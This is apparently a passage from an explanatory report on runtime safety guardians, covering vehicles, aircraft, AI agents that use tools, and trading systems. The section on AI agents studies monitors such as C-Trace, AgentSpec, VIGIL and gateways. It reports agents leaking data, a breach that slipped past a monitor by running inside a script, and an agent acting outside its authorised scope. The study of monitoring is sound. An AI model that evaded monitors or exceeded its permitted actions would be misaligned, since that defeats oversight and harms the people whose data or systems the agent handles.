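The warehouse robot has only a few possible moves, but a car's accelerator and brakes can take any value within a range. A guardian can therefore reduce a command by just enough to keep the car within its limit. Engineers often do this with a control barrier function, written h, which measures the remaining margin. It is positive within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The guardian lets the margin shrink only in proportion to its size:

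dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ (gamma) is a positive number called the gain. For a speed limit of 30 m/s, the margin is h = 30 − v. It shrinks at the same rate as the car accelerates, so the permitted acceleration a is:

a ≤ γ(30 − v)

At 28 m/s, which is 2 m/s below the limit, a car with a gain of 0.5 per second may accelerate at up to 0.5 × 2 = 1 m/s². If the operational system requests 2 m/s², the guardian cuts the request to 1 m/s². It leaves a request for 0.8 m/s² unchanged. The cap falls to 0.5 m/s² at 29 m/s and to zero at the 30 m/s limit. If a downhill slope pushes the car to 31 m/s, the car must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more.

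When the guardian has one command and one limit, it only has to pick the smaller of two numbers. When it has to adjust steering and braking together, it can use the method in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), which solves a quadratic program. This optimisation finds, among the commands that satisfy the limits, the one closest to the requested command, measured by the squared difference. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), written with cars in mind, adds performance goals to the same calculation. A car could then hold its set speed unless the limits prevent it.

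The gain determines how early the guardian acts. With a gain of 2, the cap at 28 m/s is 4 m/s², so a request for 2 m/s² would pass until the car reached 29 m/s. A guardian with a high gain interferes less often but leaves less room for error. The formula also assumes that the guardian adjusts its command continuously. If a guardian with a gain of 2 updated its command only once a second, it could allow 4 m/s² for a full second from 28 m/s and let the car reach 32 m/s.

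The formula can also require harder braking than the vehicle can achieve. Suppose the limit drops from 30 to 14 m/s at a sign while the car is travelling at 28 m/s. With a gain of 0.5, the formula immediately requires braking at 7 m/s², which a loaded lorry might be unable to do. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the guarantee therefore holds only if, from every state in the safe set, some available command satisfies each limit. Designers have to account for braking capacity when they define the margin.

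A correction can keep a system lawful but leave it stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem. An equilibrium is a state in which the corrected system comes to rest. If a robot is ordered to drive straight towards a goal behind a wide barrier, the smallest correction that avoids a collision may be to stand still, so the robot never arrives. A self-driving car could get stuck in the same way behind a broken-down van on a road with a solid centre line.

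### Switching to a fallback

In the Simplex architecture, the guardian discards the operational system's command and hands control to a fallback. The main difficulty is deciding when to switch. One method is to predict where the system will be after the requested command and simulate the fallback from that position. If the fallback could still reach a safe state without breaking the rule, the guardian allows the command. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, which it can do because the previous check showed that it works from the present position.

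Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a barrier at 10 m/s. Its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², which stops it in 10 metres, and the guardian checks every half second.

| Distance to barrier now | Distance after another half second at 10 m/s | Distance needed to stop | Guardian's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 15 m | 10 m | Allow |
| 15 m | 10 m | 10 m | Allow |
| 10 m | 5 m | 10 m | Brake now |

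The vehicle stops exactly at the barrier, so a real design would add a buffer for worn brakes or a wet surface. The guardian does not need to predict what the operational system would have done next. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the check therefore does not become harder as the operational system grows more complex, and engineers need not verify it again after every update. The paper warns that engineers still need some confidence in the operational system.

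Even the fallback can be an unverified program, as long as a trusted checker simulates each escape path it proposes. If the fallback fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one that passed the check. Engineers need to trust only the checker and its model of the vehicle.

The escape path has to end in a state the system can stay in. A car can stand still, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle at a safe height. Designers must also decide when the fallback gives back control. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, control may switch back and forth, which wears out machinery and jolts passengers. The fallback can instead keep control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

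Rules can also conflict during an emergency, such as when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may pull the aircraft up even if that takes it across the airspace boundary. A combined program could look for a manoeuvre that obeys both rules, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. A regulator that wants a guardian to enforce several rules has to rank them beforehand, because there will be no time to consult anyone during the emergency.

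### Large and learned controllers

These methods check commands without analysing how the operational system produced them, so they can also protect a system controlled by a neural network. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a shield that replaces the network's unsafe outputs with safe actions.

The surroundings are harder to handle than the network. A shield for one warehouse robot has to cover eight positions, but two robots have 64 combinations of positions and ten have more than a billion. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports the same difficulty with safe sets that engineers calculate in advance. For complex systems, the calculation may be impossible or may produce a set much smaller than necessary, which makes the guardian too restrictive. Simulating the fallback during operation is usually feasible because it involves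 only one manoeuvre at a time, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

Rules can also change while a system is running. A shield calculated for one speed limit may be wrong a kilometre later, where the limit is different. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) addresses rules whose form stays the same while a value changes. Many regulatory parameters change in this way, so a practical guardian would need to update its shield without repeating the whole calculation.

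Most of these filters look only a short way ahead. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work concentrates on immediate dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. This framework checks whether a high-level command still allows the vehicle to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A regulatory guardian would also need to look further ahead. For example, an electric van might take a wrong turn and no longer have enough charge to get home without crossing a restricted zone. A filter that only detects the zone's boundary could stop the van there but could not get it home.

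### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the student pilot, to F-16s in 2014. It is structured like a Simplex guardian, but the untrusted controller is a human pilot, and the system prevents a crash into the ground rather than a breach of the law. Its fallback is one fixed manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. Auto GCAS predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with stored terrain data. If the path would touch the terrain or a buffer above it, the system takes over, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.

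The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. To avoid doing harm, the system lets the pilot interrupt a recovery, and it does not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed or if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. MCAS, by contrast, kept acting on a false sensor reading. To avoid interfering, Auto GCAS stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off or choose smaller buffers for low flying.

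Researchers ran a study with pilots in 1995 to decide what counted as interference. The pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery is acceptable only if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have been too late to clear the ground. By then, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system should take over only from a pilot who has not noticed the danger or cannot respond.

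The designers needed such a strict standard because pilots could turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off, and they would then lose its protection. A few extra recoveries made as a precaution could therefore have led to more deaths than they prevented.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The totals may differ because they date from different times. Some of the cases are strong evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft alone. Popular Science reports two more such cases over the Nevada Test and Training Range, in which the system took over at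 about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the recovery and helped complete it.

The number of saves does not show how often the system acted needlessly or failed to act. AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable F-16 into the ground, a type of accident that causes 75% of F-16 fatalities. The 98% figure is a claim about the system's capability, which the number of saves alone cannot confirm. The system was added to the F-35 in 2019, and technicians were still servicing F-16 units in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

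Auto GCAS has an advantage over most guardians because pulling up is almost always the right response when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. No manoeuvre is right as consistently for a car in a city.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi braked just before impact, hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

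About a twentieth of a second later, the car moved off again to pull over, dragging the woman trapped underneath it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. The manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk is not necessarily as low as possible.

The car's software wrongly classified the frontal impact as a side impact, after which leaving the traffic lane might have been sensible. The woman was so close that the car's body largely hid her from its lidar, a laser sensor that detects objects. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. When her body resisted the car's movement, a front wheel began to spin. The car treated this as a traction problem and stopped,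 still without recognising that someone was underneath. If it had not stopped, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent, which wrote the technical report, found no hardware or software failure, but it did find that an error in the car's map had contributed to the decision to move. A guardian that checked only for malfunctions would have detected little wrong. The car needed a check on whether the person it had been tracking moments earlier was now somewhere safe.

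Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their approval before moving. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have favoured pulling over quickly because the company had faced intense criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. If so, that criticism made a more serious harm more likely.

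Sources disagree on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman, using Exponent's data, notes that the car would have missed her if it had begun braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Almost five seconds before impact, the car had also predicted paths for her and the other vehicle that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility.

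A guardian could have intervened even earlier. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane for the first time, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian on a crossing to slow down or take other action to protect the pedestrian. A guardian could enforce a simple version of that rule by forbidding the car to accelerate towards an occupied crossing. This would have required much less information than working out what was under the car after the crash. It might also have given the car more time to brake, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the injuries.

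The evidence comes largely from Cruise's side. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the law firm behind the main report had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Parts of the technical report are also redacted. But Cruise acknowledged the fault in the pull-over. In November 2023 it recalled 950 vehicles because, in its words to NHTSA, the software could make a car "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary".

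Remaining stationary was right in this case, but it would be a poor rule for every emergency.

| Situation | Stop immediately | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| A person is trapped under the car | Safest until rescuers arrive | Drags the person |
| The car is on a level crossing | A train may hit it | Safe only if the car first clears the tracks |
| The cameras fail in a motorway's fast lane | Traffic behind may hit it | The car must change lanes without its cameras |
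| An ambulance is behind the car on a narrow street | Blocks the ambulance | Lets the ambulance pass |

Shields, barrier functions and fallbacks guarantee that a system inside its safe set can stay there, but the guarantee ends if another driver's mistake pushes the system out. Every remaining action may then carry some risk, and the guardian has to choose the least harmful one when its information is worst, because a collision can hide people from the sensors and make earlier predictions useless.

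Koopman's minimum condition is that the car should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. A guardian could apply this by blocking all movement after a possible collision with a person until remote staff approve moving the car. The wait may hold up traffic for several minutes, but even a small chance that someone is under the car justifies the delay. The rule would need an exception for a car on a level crossing or next to a fire, and the car would have to detect those dangers with the same sensors that had just failed to track a person.

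## Monitors for AI agents that use software tools

A guardian for an AI agent can often refuse an email or a payment safely, but it must identify which ones to refuse. Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare a quarterly report. On one run, the agent reads the sales database, draws some charts and saves the report in a shared folder. On the next, it also looks up customer accounts, fetches a competitor's prices from the web and emails the result to an outside consultant. The agent's language model chooses each step as it goes, so nobody can check the full sequence in advance.

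The agent may have permission for every step of the second run, including reading customer accounts and sending email. The sequence of steps causes the breach, because the email may contain what the agent read earlier. A breach can also involve two agents. Banks separate advisers who know about pending deals from traders who could profit from that knowledge. If an advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent, the data may reach the trading agent even though both agents stay within their permissions. A guardian that monitors only one of the agents cannot detect this.

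### Judging a step by the steps before it

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, represent each policy as a function that a guardian evaluates before the agent takes its next step:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = the probability that step s breaks the policy

- A is the agent, including details such as its registered purpose and risk class.
- P is the path, meaning the steps the agent has completed so far.
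- s is the proposed step and its input. Its output is still unknown.
- Σ (the Greek letter sigma) is the state of the organisation, such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

One of their example policies covers sensitive data. Suppose a company rates its data from 0 to 10 for sensitivity, and the agent has read a customer file rated 6. If the agent then proposes sending an external email, the policy returns 0.6. If it proposes saving a file internally, the policy returns 0. The security automaton that stops a bank's agent from making external transfers after it has read restricted data is a simpler policy of the same kind that returns only 0 or 1.

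The 0.6 is a ratio of sensitivity ratings, and nobody has measured how often such emails leak data. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating these risks is an open problem. They combine the results of several policies with the formula 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, so results of 0.6 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64. The formula is correct only if the policies fail independently, so two policies that respond to the same customer file would count the same risk twice.

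The organisation then sets a risk budget and tries to complete as much useful work as possible within it, so the guardian can't appear successful by blocking everything. But only the score of each task's last step counts towards the budget. If the guardian allowed the email at 0.6 and the agent then finished by saving a file, the sensitive-data policy would add nothing to the total.

Simpler controls do less than the policy function. Companies often give an agent instructions, such as "never send customer data without approval". These make a forbidden step less likely but do not evaluate or stop it, so Kaptein and colleagues do not count them as a policy function. Access permissions do stop steps, but they are a special case of the function that considers only the agent and the type of step, and ignores the path. An agent with permission to read a database and send email can therefore leak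 the data, and removing either permission would also prevent its lawful work.

The function treats human approval as another step in the path, so a policy can block an external email unless the path already includes an approval. The policy must still specify when to ask for approval, because a person who receives hundreds of requests a day may approve them without reading them.

Kaptein and colleagues present no implementation or experimental results. Their paper supports the claim that evaluating some rules requires the agent's path, but it doesn't show that a guardian can evaluate those rules accurately.

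### A shopping agent under data-protection law

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built and tested C-Trace, a monitor that checks whether AI agents comply with four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. Their main example is a shop's customer-service agent, adapted from an OpenAI sample application. The shop's policy links each of the agent's tools to a purpose, and each purpose to the personal data it requires.

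| Purpose | Tools | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Look up a customer, issue a refund, send a service notice | Email address, order number |
| Sales | Place an order | Email address, order number |
| Marketing | Send a marketing email | Email address |

C-Trace turns the conversation into a typed trace, which is a list of events of six kinds: user message, assistant message, tool call, tool result, consent and erasure. C-Trace also labels each event with the categories of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves. A refund call might carry the labels "email address", "order number" and "support".

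Four predicates, or yes-or-no conditions, then test the trace.

| GDPR principle | Condition | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Before the agent uses personal data for a purpose that needs consent, the trace must contain consent for that purpose | Sending a marketing email without recorded consent |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose must be on the shop's declared list | Exporting addresses for analytics |
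| Data minimisation | A tool call may contain only data needed for one of its purposes | Including a date of birth in a refund |
| Right to erasure | After an erasure event for a person, no later event may disclose that person's data | Reading an address back after its owner asked for deletion |

In the notation of the stop-sign rule, the consent predicate is:

G ( personal data used for purpose p ∧ p needs consent ⇒ O ( consent for p ) )

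Suppose a customer gives an email address and an order number and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the customer and issues the refund. C-Trace allows both calls because it labels them "support", which needs no consent under this policy since the shop relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis. The agent then tries to send the customer a marketing email. C-Trace labels the call "email address" and "marketing", searches the trace for consent to marketing, finds none and blocks the call. Only the shop's own consent mechanism, such as an opt-in form, can create a consent event, so a statement in the conversation doesn't count as consent.

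C-Trace forwards lawful events and blocks unlawful ones. If the only problem with an event is unnecessary data, it can redact that data instead of blocking the event. For example, it could remove a date of birth from a customer lookup, check the call again and let it proceed. Blocked events do not appear in the trace that the agent and later checks use, but a separate audit trace records every event and the decision about it.

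The predicates cover less than the principles they are named after. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, but any earlier consent satisfies the operator O, so marketing to a customer who agreed and then withdrew would still pass the check as written. The erasure predicate forbids later disclosure but does not check that the shop deletes the data. The predicates also leave out duties such as reporting data breaches. Kahani and colleagues describe the predicates as one reasonable reading of the law, which a company can replace.

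### Results with perfect labels

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on the shopping agent and on agents for an airline, a clinic and a bank. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. The researchers configured the agents not to refuse requests, to measure the monitor alone. Each agent went through 400 conversations designed to produce violations (100 for each principle) and 100 lawful ones. A separate procedure checked the resulting trace to see whether a violation had succeeded.

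Without a monitor, the shopping agent broke the consent rule in all 100 conversations aimed at that rule. It broke data minimisation in 90, purpose limitation in 59 and the erasure rule in 50. With C-Trace and perfect labels, no violation succeeded on any of the four agents, and C-Trace raised no false alarms in the lawful conversations.

The researchers point out that the perfect score follows from the design. If every label is correct and the predicates detect every violation in the labelled trace, no violation can get through. The result is useful as a test of the software but does not predict how often C-Trace would fail in a real shop.

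Presidio, a simpler Microsoft tool that detects personal data, examined each event without any record of earlier ones. It stopped most of the shopping agent's data-minimisation violations but let through 98% of its consent violations, because an email address looks the same whether or not its owner has agreed to marketing. A cruder filter blocked any tool call that contained a sensitive category of data. It stopped 98% of ordinary requests to the bank's agent, since a bank has to collect identity documents from new customers.

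### Errors in the labels

The researchers then made the labels imperfect. In one trial they randomly deleted data categories from the monitor's view, and in another they added wrong ones. The table gives the highest share, among the four agents, of violations that C-Trace failed to stop and of lawful conversations in which it raised a false alarm.

| Labels deleted or added | Consent violations missed | Purpose violations missed | Minimisation violations missed | Erasure violations missed | False alarms |
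|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 28% | 0% | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 53% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 54% |

In the marketing email example, a missing label causes the monitor to miss a breach. The consent predicate applies only to events that contain personal data. If the label "email address" is missing, the "if" part of the rule is false and the call counts as compliant, just as vehicles that never reached the stop sign counted as obeying it. The predicate works as written, but the description of the event is false.

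The hard part is recognising what personal data a sentence or free-form tool argument contains, and better logic would not correct a wrong label. Kahani and colleagues wrote the same rules in two further languages, and the versions agreed on every trace compared, 400 for one language and 720 for the other. This is good evidence that the researchers programmed the rules consistently, but all the versions would make the same mistake if they received the same wrong label. Speed is not a problem, since evaluating the predicates takes about two millionths of a second per event.

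Many real failures are also more severe than random deletion. A program that does not recognise one country's identity numbers would miss them every time, not one time in ten. The purpose column stays at zero only because the researchers left the purpose labels unchanged. C-Trace takes a call's purpose from the policy and from any purpose named in the request, so it can get purposes wrong too.

The researchers recommend testing the labelling program on a company's own conversations and blocking an event when its data category is unclear. Blocking unclear events would mean fewer missed breaches but more false alarms. That trade-off may be worthwhile for medical records, where a leak does lasting harm, but less so for order numbers.

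### Rules for single actions and for sequences

Programmers can also write rules for agents without first modelling a whole law. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One rule is triggered when an agent is about to transfer money. It checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm the transfer. Other enforcements stop the agent, substitute a different action or prompt the language model to reconsider.

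The researchers tested AgentSpec on simulated household robots, among other systems. Without it, the robots carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, including 69% of those that would damage property. AgentSpec prevented all of these actions, but it also reduced the share of safe tasks the robots completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds, which is negligible for agents that take 10 to 25 seconds per task.

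The rules also raised false alarms. In a test with an agent that writes and runs code, they flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless on inspection. These were concentrated in four risk categories, including one where the code unpacked stored data in a way that is often dangerous but was safe in this case.

Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code but prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios. One rule was meant to slow the car in fog or rain but applied only in the fast lane. Another, for robots, was meant to prevent dangerous spills but banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. A person could find both mistakes by reading the rules before anyone used them.

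Li and colleagues designed the monitor VIGIL for breaches that develop over several steps. It converts tool calls into events that record which file or result each step used. When the agent proposes a call, a solver (a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together) determines whether the call would break the policy. In one of their examples, an agent processes video for a self-driving car. The policy requires the agent to validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it to locate moving objects. The agent skips this check, so its final output rests on an unverified estimate, even though it passes a format test. VIGIL identifies the step that used the estimate as the one to block.

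Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 recorded agent runs, 72 of which broke a policy. The alternatives included Progent, which allows only listed tool calls, and a language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which read each trace in full.

| Monitor | Breaches caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 lawful runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
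| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |

VIGIL's developers ran the comparison and chose runs in which many breaches depended on earlier steps, which favours VIGIL. They attribute AgentSpec's result to its judging one pending action at a time. But Wang and colleagues describe AgentSpec checks that receive the agent's earlier steps as input, so the result may partly reflect the rules written for this test. On another set of runs, where a single call usually revealed the breach, AgentSpec, VIGIL and the judge each caught more than 96% of breaches. Keeping a record of earlier steps is therefore most useful for rules about the order of steps and the movement of data, and adds little for rules that forbid a single command.

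VIGIL also depends on a language model, which translates each written policy into a formal one. In one false alarm, the written policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk" and VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment. Translation accounts for most of the delay. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per trace on average, of which the solver used 0.27 seconds. A company could save and reuse a translated policy, which would reduce the delay and give someone a chance to check the translation.

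### Language models as judges

A language-model judge reads the policy and the agent's proposed action and decides whether the action complies. It can handle rules that are difficult to write as exact conditions, such as a ban on misleading customers. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a flight-booking agent against 20 company policies. They wrote exact tests for 16 of them and initially used a language-model judge for the other four, including one that required the agent to get explicit confirmation before changing a booking. After comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, they rescored all their methods without the judge.

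A judge's errors are hard to count because people and exact rules may disagree about what the law requires. Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to assess 251 violations that their own procedure had identified. The model agreed with 88% of them, including every erasure violation but only 71% of the consent violations. The researchers attribute the lower figure to real ambiguity about when a support service's message needs consent. If they are right, a more capable judge would not resolve the disagreement, because someone with legal authority has to choose between the readings.

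Judges are also slower than rules. In *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), explicit rules took 0.01 milliseconds, while a small model that chooses directly between allowing, blocking and asking a person took 74.5 milliseconds. A separate trial compared this small model with a full language-model judge on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

| | Small model | Language-model judge |
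|---|---|---|
| Average review time per ordinary task | 1.33 seconds | 4.80 seconds |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 51 of 64 | 57 of 64 |

The small model was faster but refused more actions. The difference of six tasks could be due to chance. The trial gives no evidence about safety, because the researchers found no violations with either guard or without one.

Another test by Hu and colleagues matters more for regulation, because laws change. They shortened the permitted data-retention period in a written policy from 90 to 30 days without retraining the small model. One of the model's two outputs rates an action as safe or unsafe, and the other labels it "compliant" or "violation". The safety output changed correctly for all six actions that had become unlawful, but the compliance output still labelled all six as compliant. In a rule-based monitor, the same amendment requires changing one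 number, and the result is certain. An operator that uses a model would have to retest it after every change in the law, including on actions that should remain lawful.

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same case. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) warns that fixing the model's version and reducing the randomness of its answers does not guarantee identical responses. This conflicts with Kaptein and colleagues' requirement that policy functions be deterministic, so that an auditor can repeat a decision and get the same result. They would record the judge's verdict as a step in the path and have an exact rule respond to it. An auditor could then confirm that the guardian had followed the verdict, but not that the verdict was right.

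*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a small judge model that reads the policies its operator supplies. On a test with varying policies, it scored 88.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed breaches and false alarms, while a much larger model scored 88.8. The small judge was still slow, with a reported latency of 7.45 seconds.

For most regulatory limits, it is better to have a language model interpret text and an exact rule make the decision. The model might label an email as containing health data, and the rule would then determine whether the agent may send it. The model can still mislabel the email, but people can inspect the label, and when the law is amended, they can update the rule without changing the model. A language model that judges the whole case is better suited to vague standards, where no exact rule exists, and to advising, where it refers doubtful cases to a person.

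The commercial term "guardian agents" is too broad to capture this difference. A buyer needs to know whether a product lets a language model make the decision or uses one only to interpret text before applying fixed rules, and whether the product can block an action or only report it.

### Actions that never reach the monitor

A monitor controls only the actions that pass through it. VIGIL missed a breach when an agent ran a script that created an archive and then deleted the original file. The policy required a check between the two steps, but both happened inside the script, and VIGIL observed only that the agent had started it. In several incidents reported in 2026, agents acted outside their authorised scope. In one of these, according to Li and colleagues, an agent ran out of control in a researcher's inbox.

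Engineers can reduce this problem by controlling who holds the passwords and keys. In *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), the agent can only propose an action. A gateway allows or denies it, and a separate component carries out the allowed actions. Only that component has the credentials to change anything. If the agent has no password for the payment system, it cannot make a payment without going through the gateway. Asking the agent to consult its guardian before each payment would not ensure this.

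A fourth component in this design keeps a signed record of each action. Every entry identifies the decision that authorised the action and includes a hash of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The record also stores the information the agent received, so an auditor can replay the run even if a website or database has since changed.

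Suppose an agent has permission to look up share prices but proposes to buy shares. The gateway denies the order and records the denial. If the record then shows a purchase resulting from the denied order, an automatic check rejects the whole record as invalid. But if the purchase went unrecorded, the check would not detect it. Rhodes and Kang's proof of their guarantee therefore assumes that the record captures every effect, which they leave each operator to ensure. In a preliminary test on one machine, the checks and records added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task. The test does not show how the design would perform across a large organisation. Both researchers work for the company AlphaBitCore.

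The record proves that the gateway authorised an action, but an auditor also needs to know which rules the gateway was applying at the time. The policy cards proposed by Mavračić could supply this information. Each card has a version number and dates of validity, so an auditor can compare two versions and see what changed. The card also lists the evidence that the operator must log, how long to keep it and how often to review it. A program rejects a card if the operator would delete the records before the next review. A gateway still has to enforce the card's rules, because an agent that only reads its card is no different from one that follows written instructions.

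These methods require the operator to place a gateway in front of the agent, but a company that uses another firm's agent may receive only a log of completed actions. Kaptein and colleagues note that a guardian can then detect a breach and raise an alert, but cannot prevent it. In the shopping example, it would detect the missing consent only after the customer had received the marketing email.

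## Automatic limits already in force in trading, drones and cars

US stockbrokers have had to run automatic checks on their orders since 2011, and the European Union has similar rules for firms that trade by algorithm. Before an order reaches an exchange, a program rejects it if it exceeds preset limits. This is close to what the Etzionis wanted from a guardian, although the checks apply to orders from human traders as well as from programs. EU law also requires many drones to warn their pilots about restricted airspace, and new cars to alert drivers who exceed the speed limit, but pilots and drivers can ignore the warnings.

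### The trading rules

The US Market Access Rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access through their own connection. These firms must reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that have an inappropriate price or size, look like duplicates, or break a legal requirement, such as a ban on a person trading a particular security.

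The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls but gives no figures, so each firm has to choose its own regulatory parameters, much as the developer of an automated car has to put a number on "sufficient distance". The rule is stricter about who operates the controls, which must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen them. The broker may delegate some of the legal checks, but not the financial ones, to a customer that is itself a registered broker, though the delegating broker remains responsible for them. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

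The EU's technical standard, known as RTS 6, is more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to apply these limits:

- Price collars block orders outside a set price range.
- Maximum values and volumes block unusually large orders.
- Message limits stop a program from flooding an exchange with new orders, changes and cancellations.
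- Execution throttles count how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system shuts down until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Firms still set their own limits, but the standard requires them to count each order towards those limits as soon as they send it, without waiting to learn whether a trade followed.

RTS 6 also lets a firm submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it.

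If the limits fail, the firm needs a kill function, which immediately cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader produced each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. The function cannot reverse completed trades, so RTS 6 also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. The US rule's text does not mention a kill function.

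Firms must also run automatic surveillance for market manipulation, but the alerts can wait until the next trading day, when staff investigate them. Manipulation often shows only in a pattern of orders, so a program that checks one order at a time cannot reliably block it. Alerts for signs of disorderly trading must appear within five seconds, when staff may still be able to stop it.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

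The US rule had been in force for about a year when software failed at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. A program called a router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the signal meant for the new code activated it. The old function had originally stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter it relied on to do this in 2005 and never retested the function.

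On 1 August, the server received customer orders and kept trading on them long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, 212 small orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and it lost over $460 million.

Knight's controls against erroneous orders checked orders entering the router, but no adequate control checked what it sent out. A program that compared the two could have found that the router was sending orders for far more shares than customers had requested. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this information to the router. A price limit applied to some of the router's orders, but not to those for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included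 all 212 orders.

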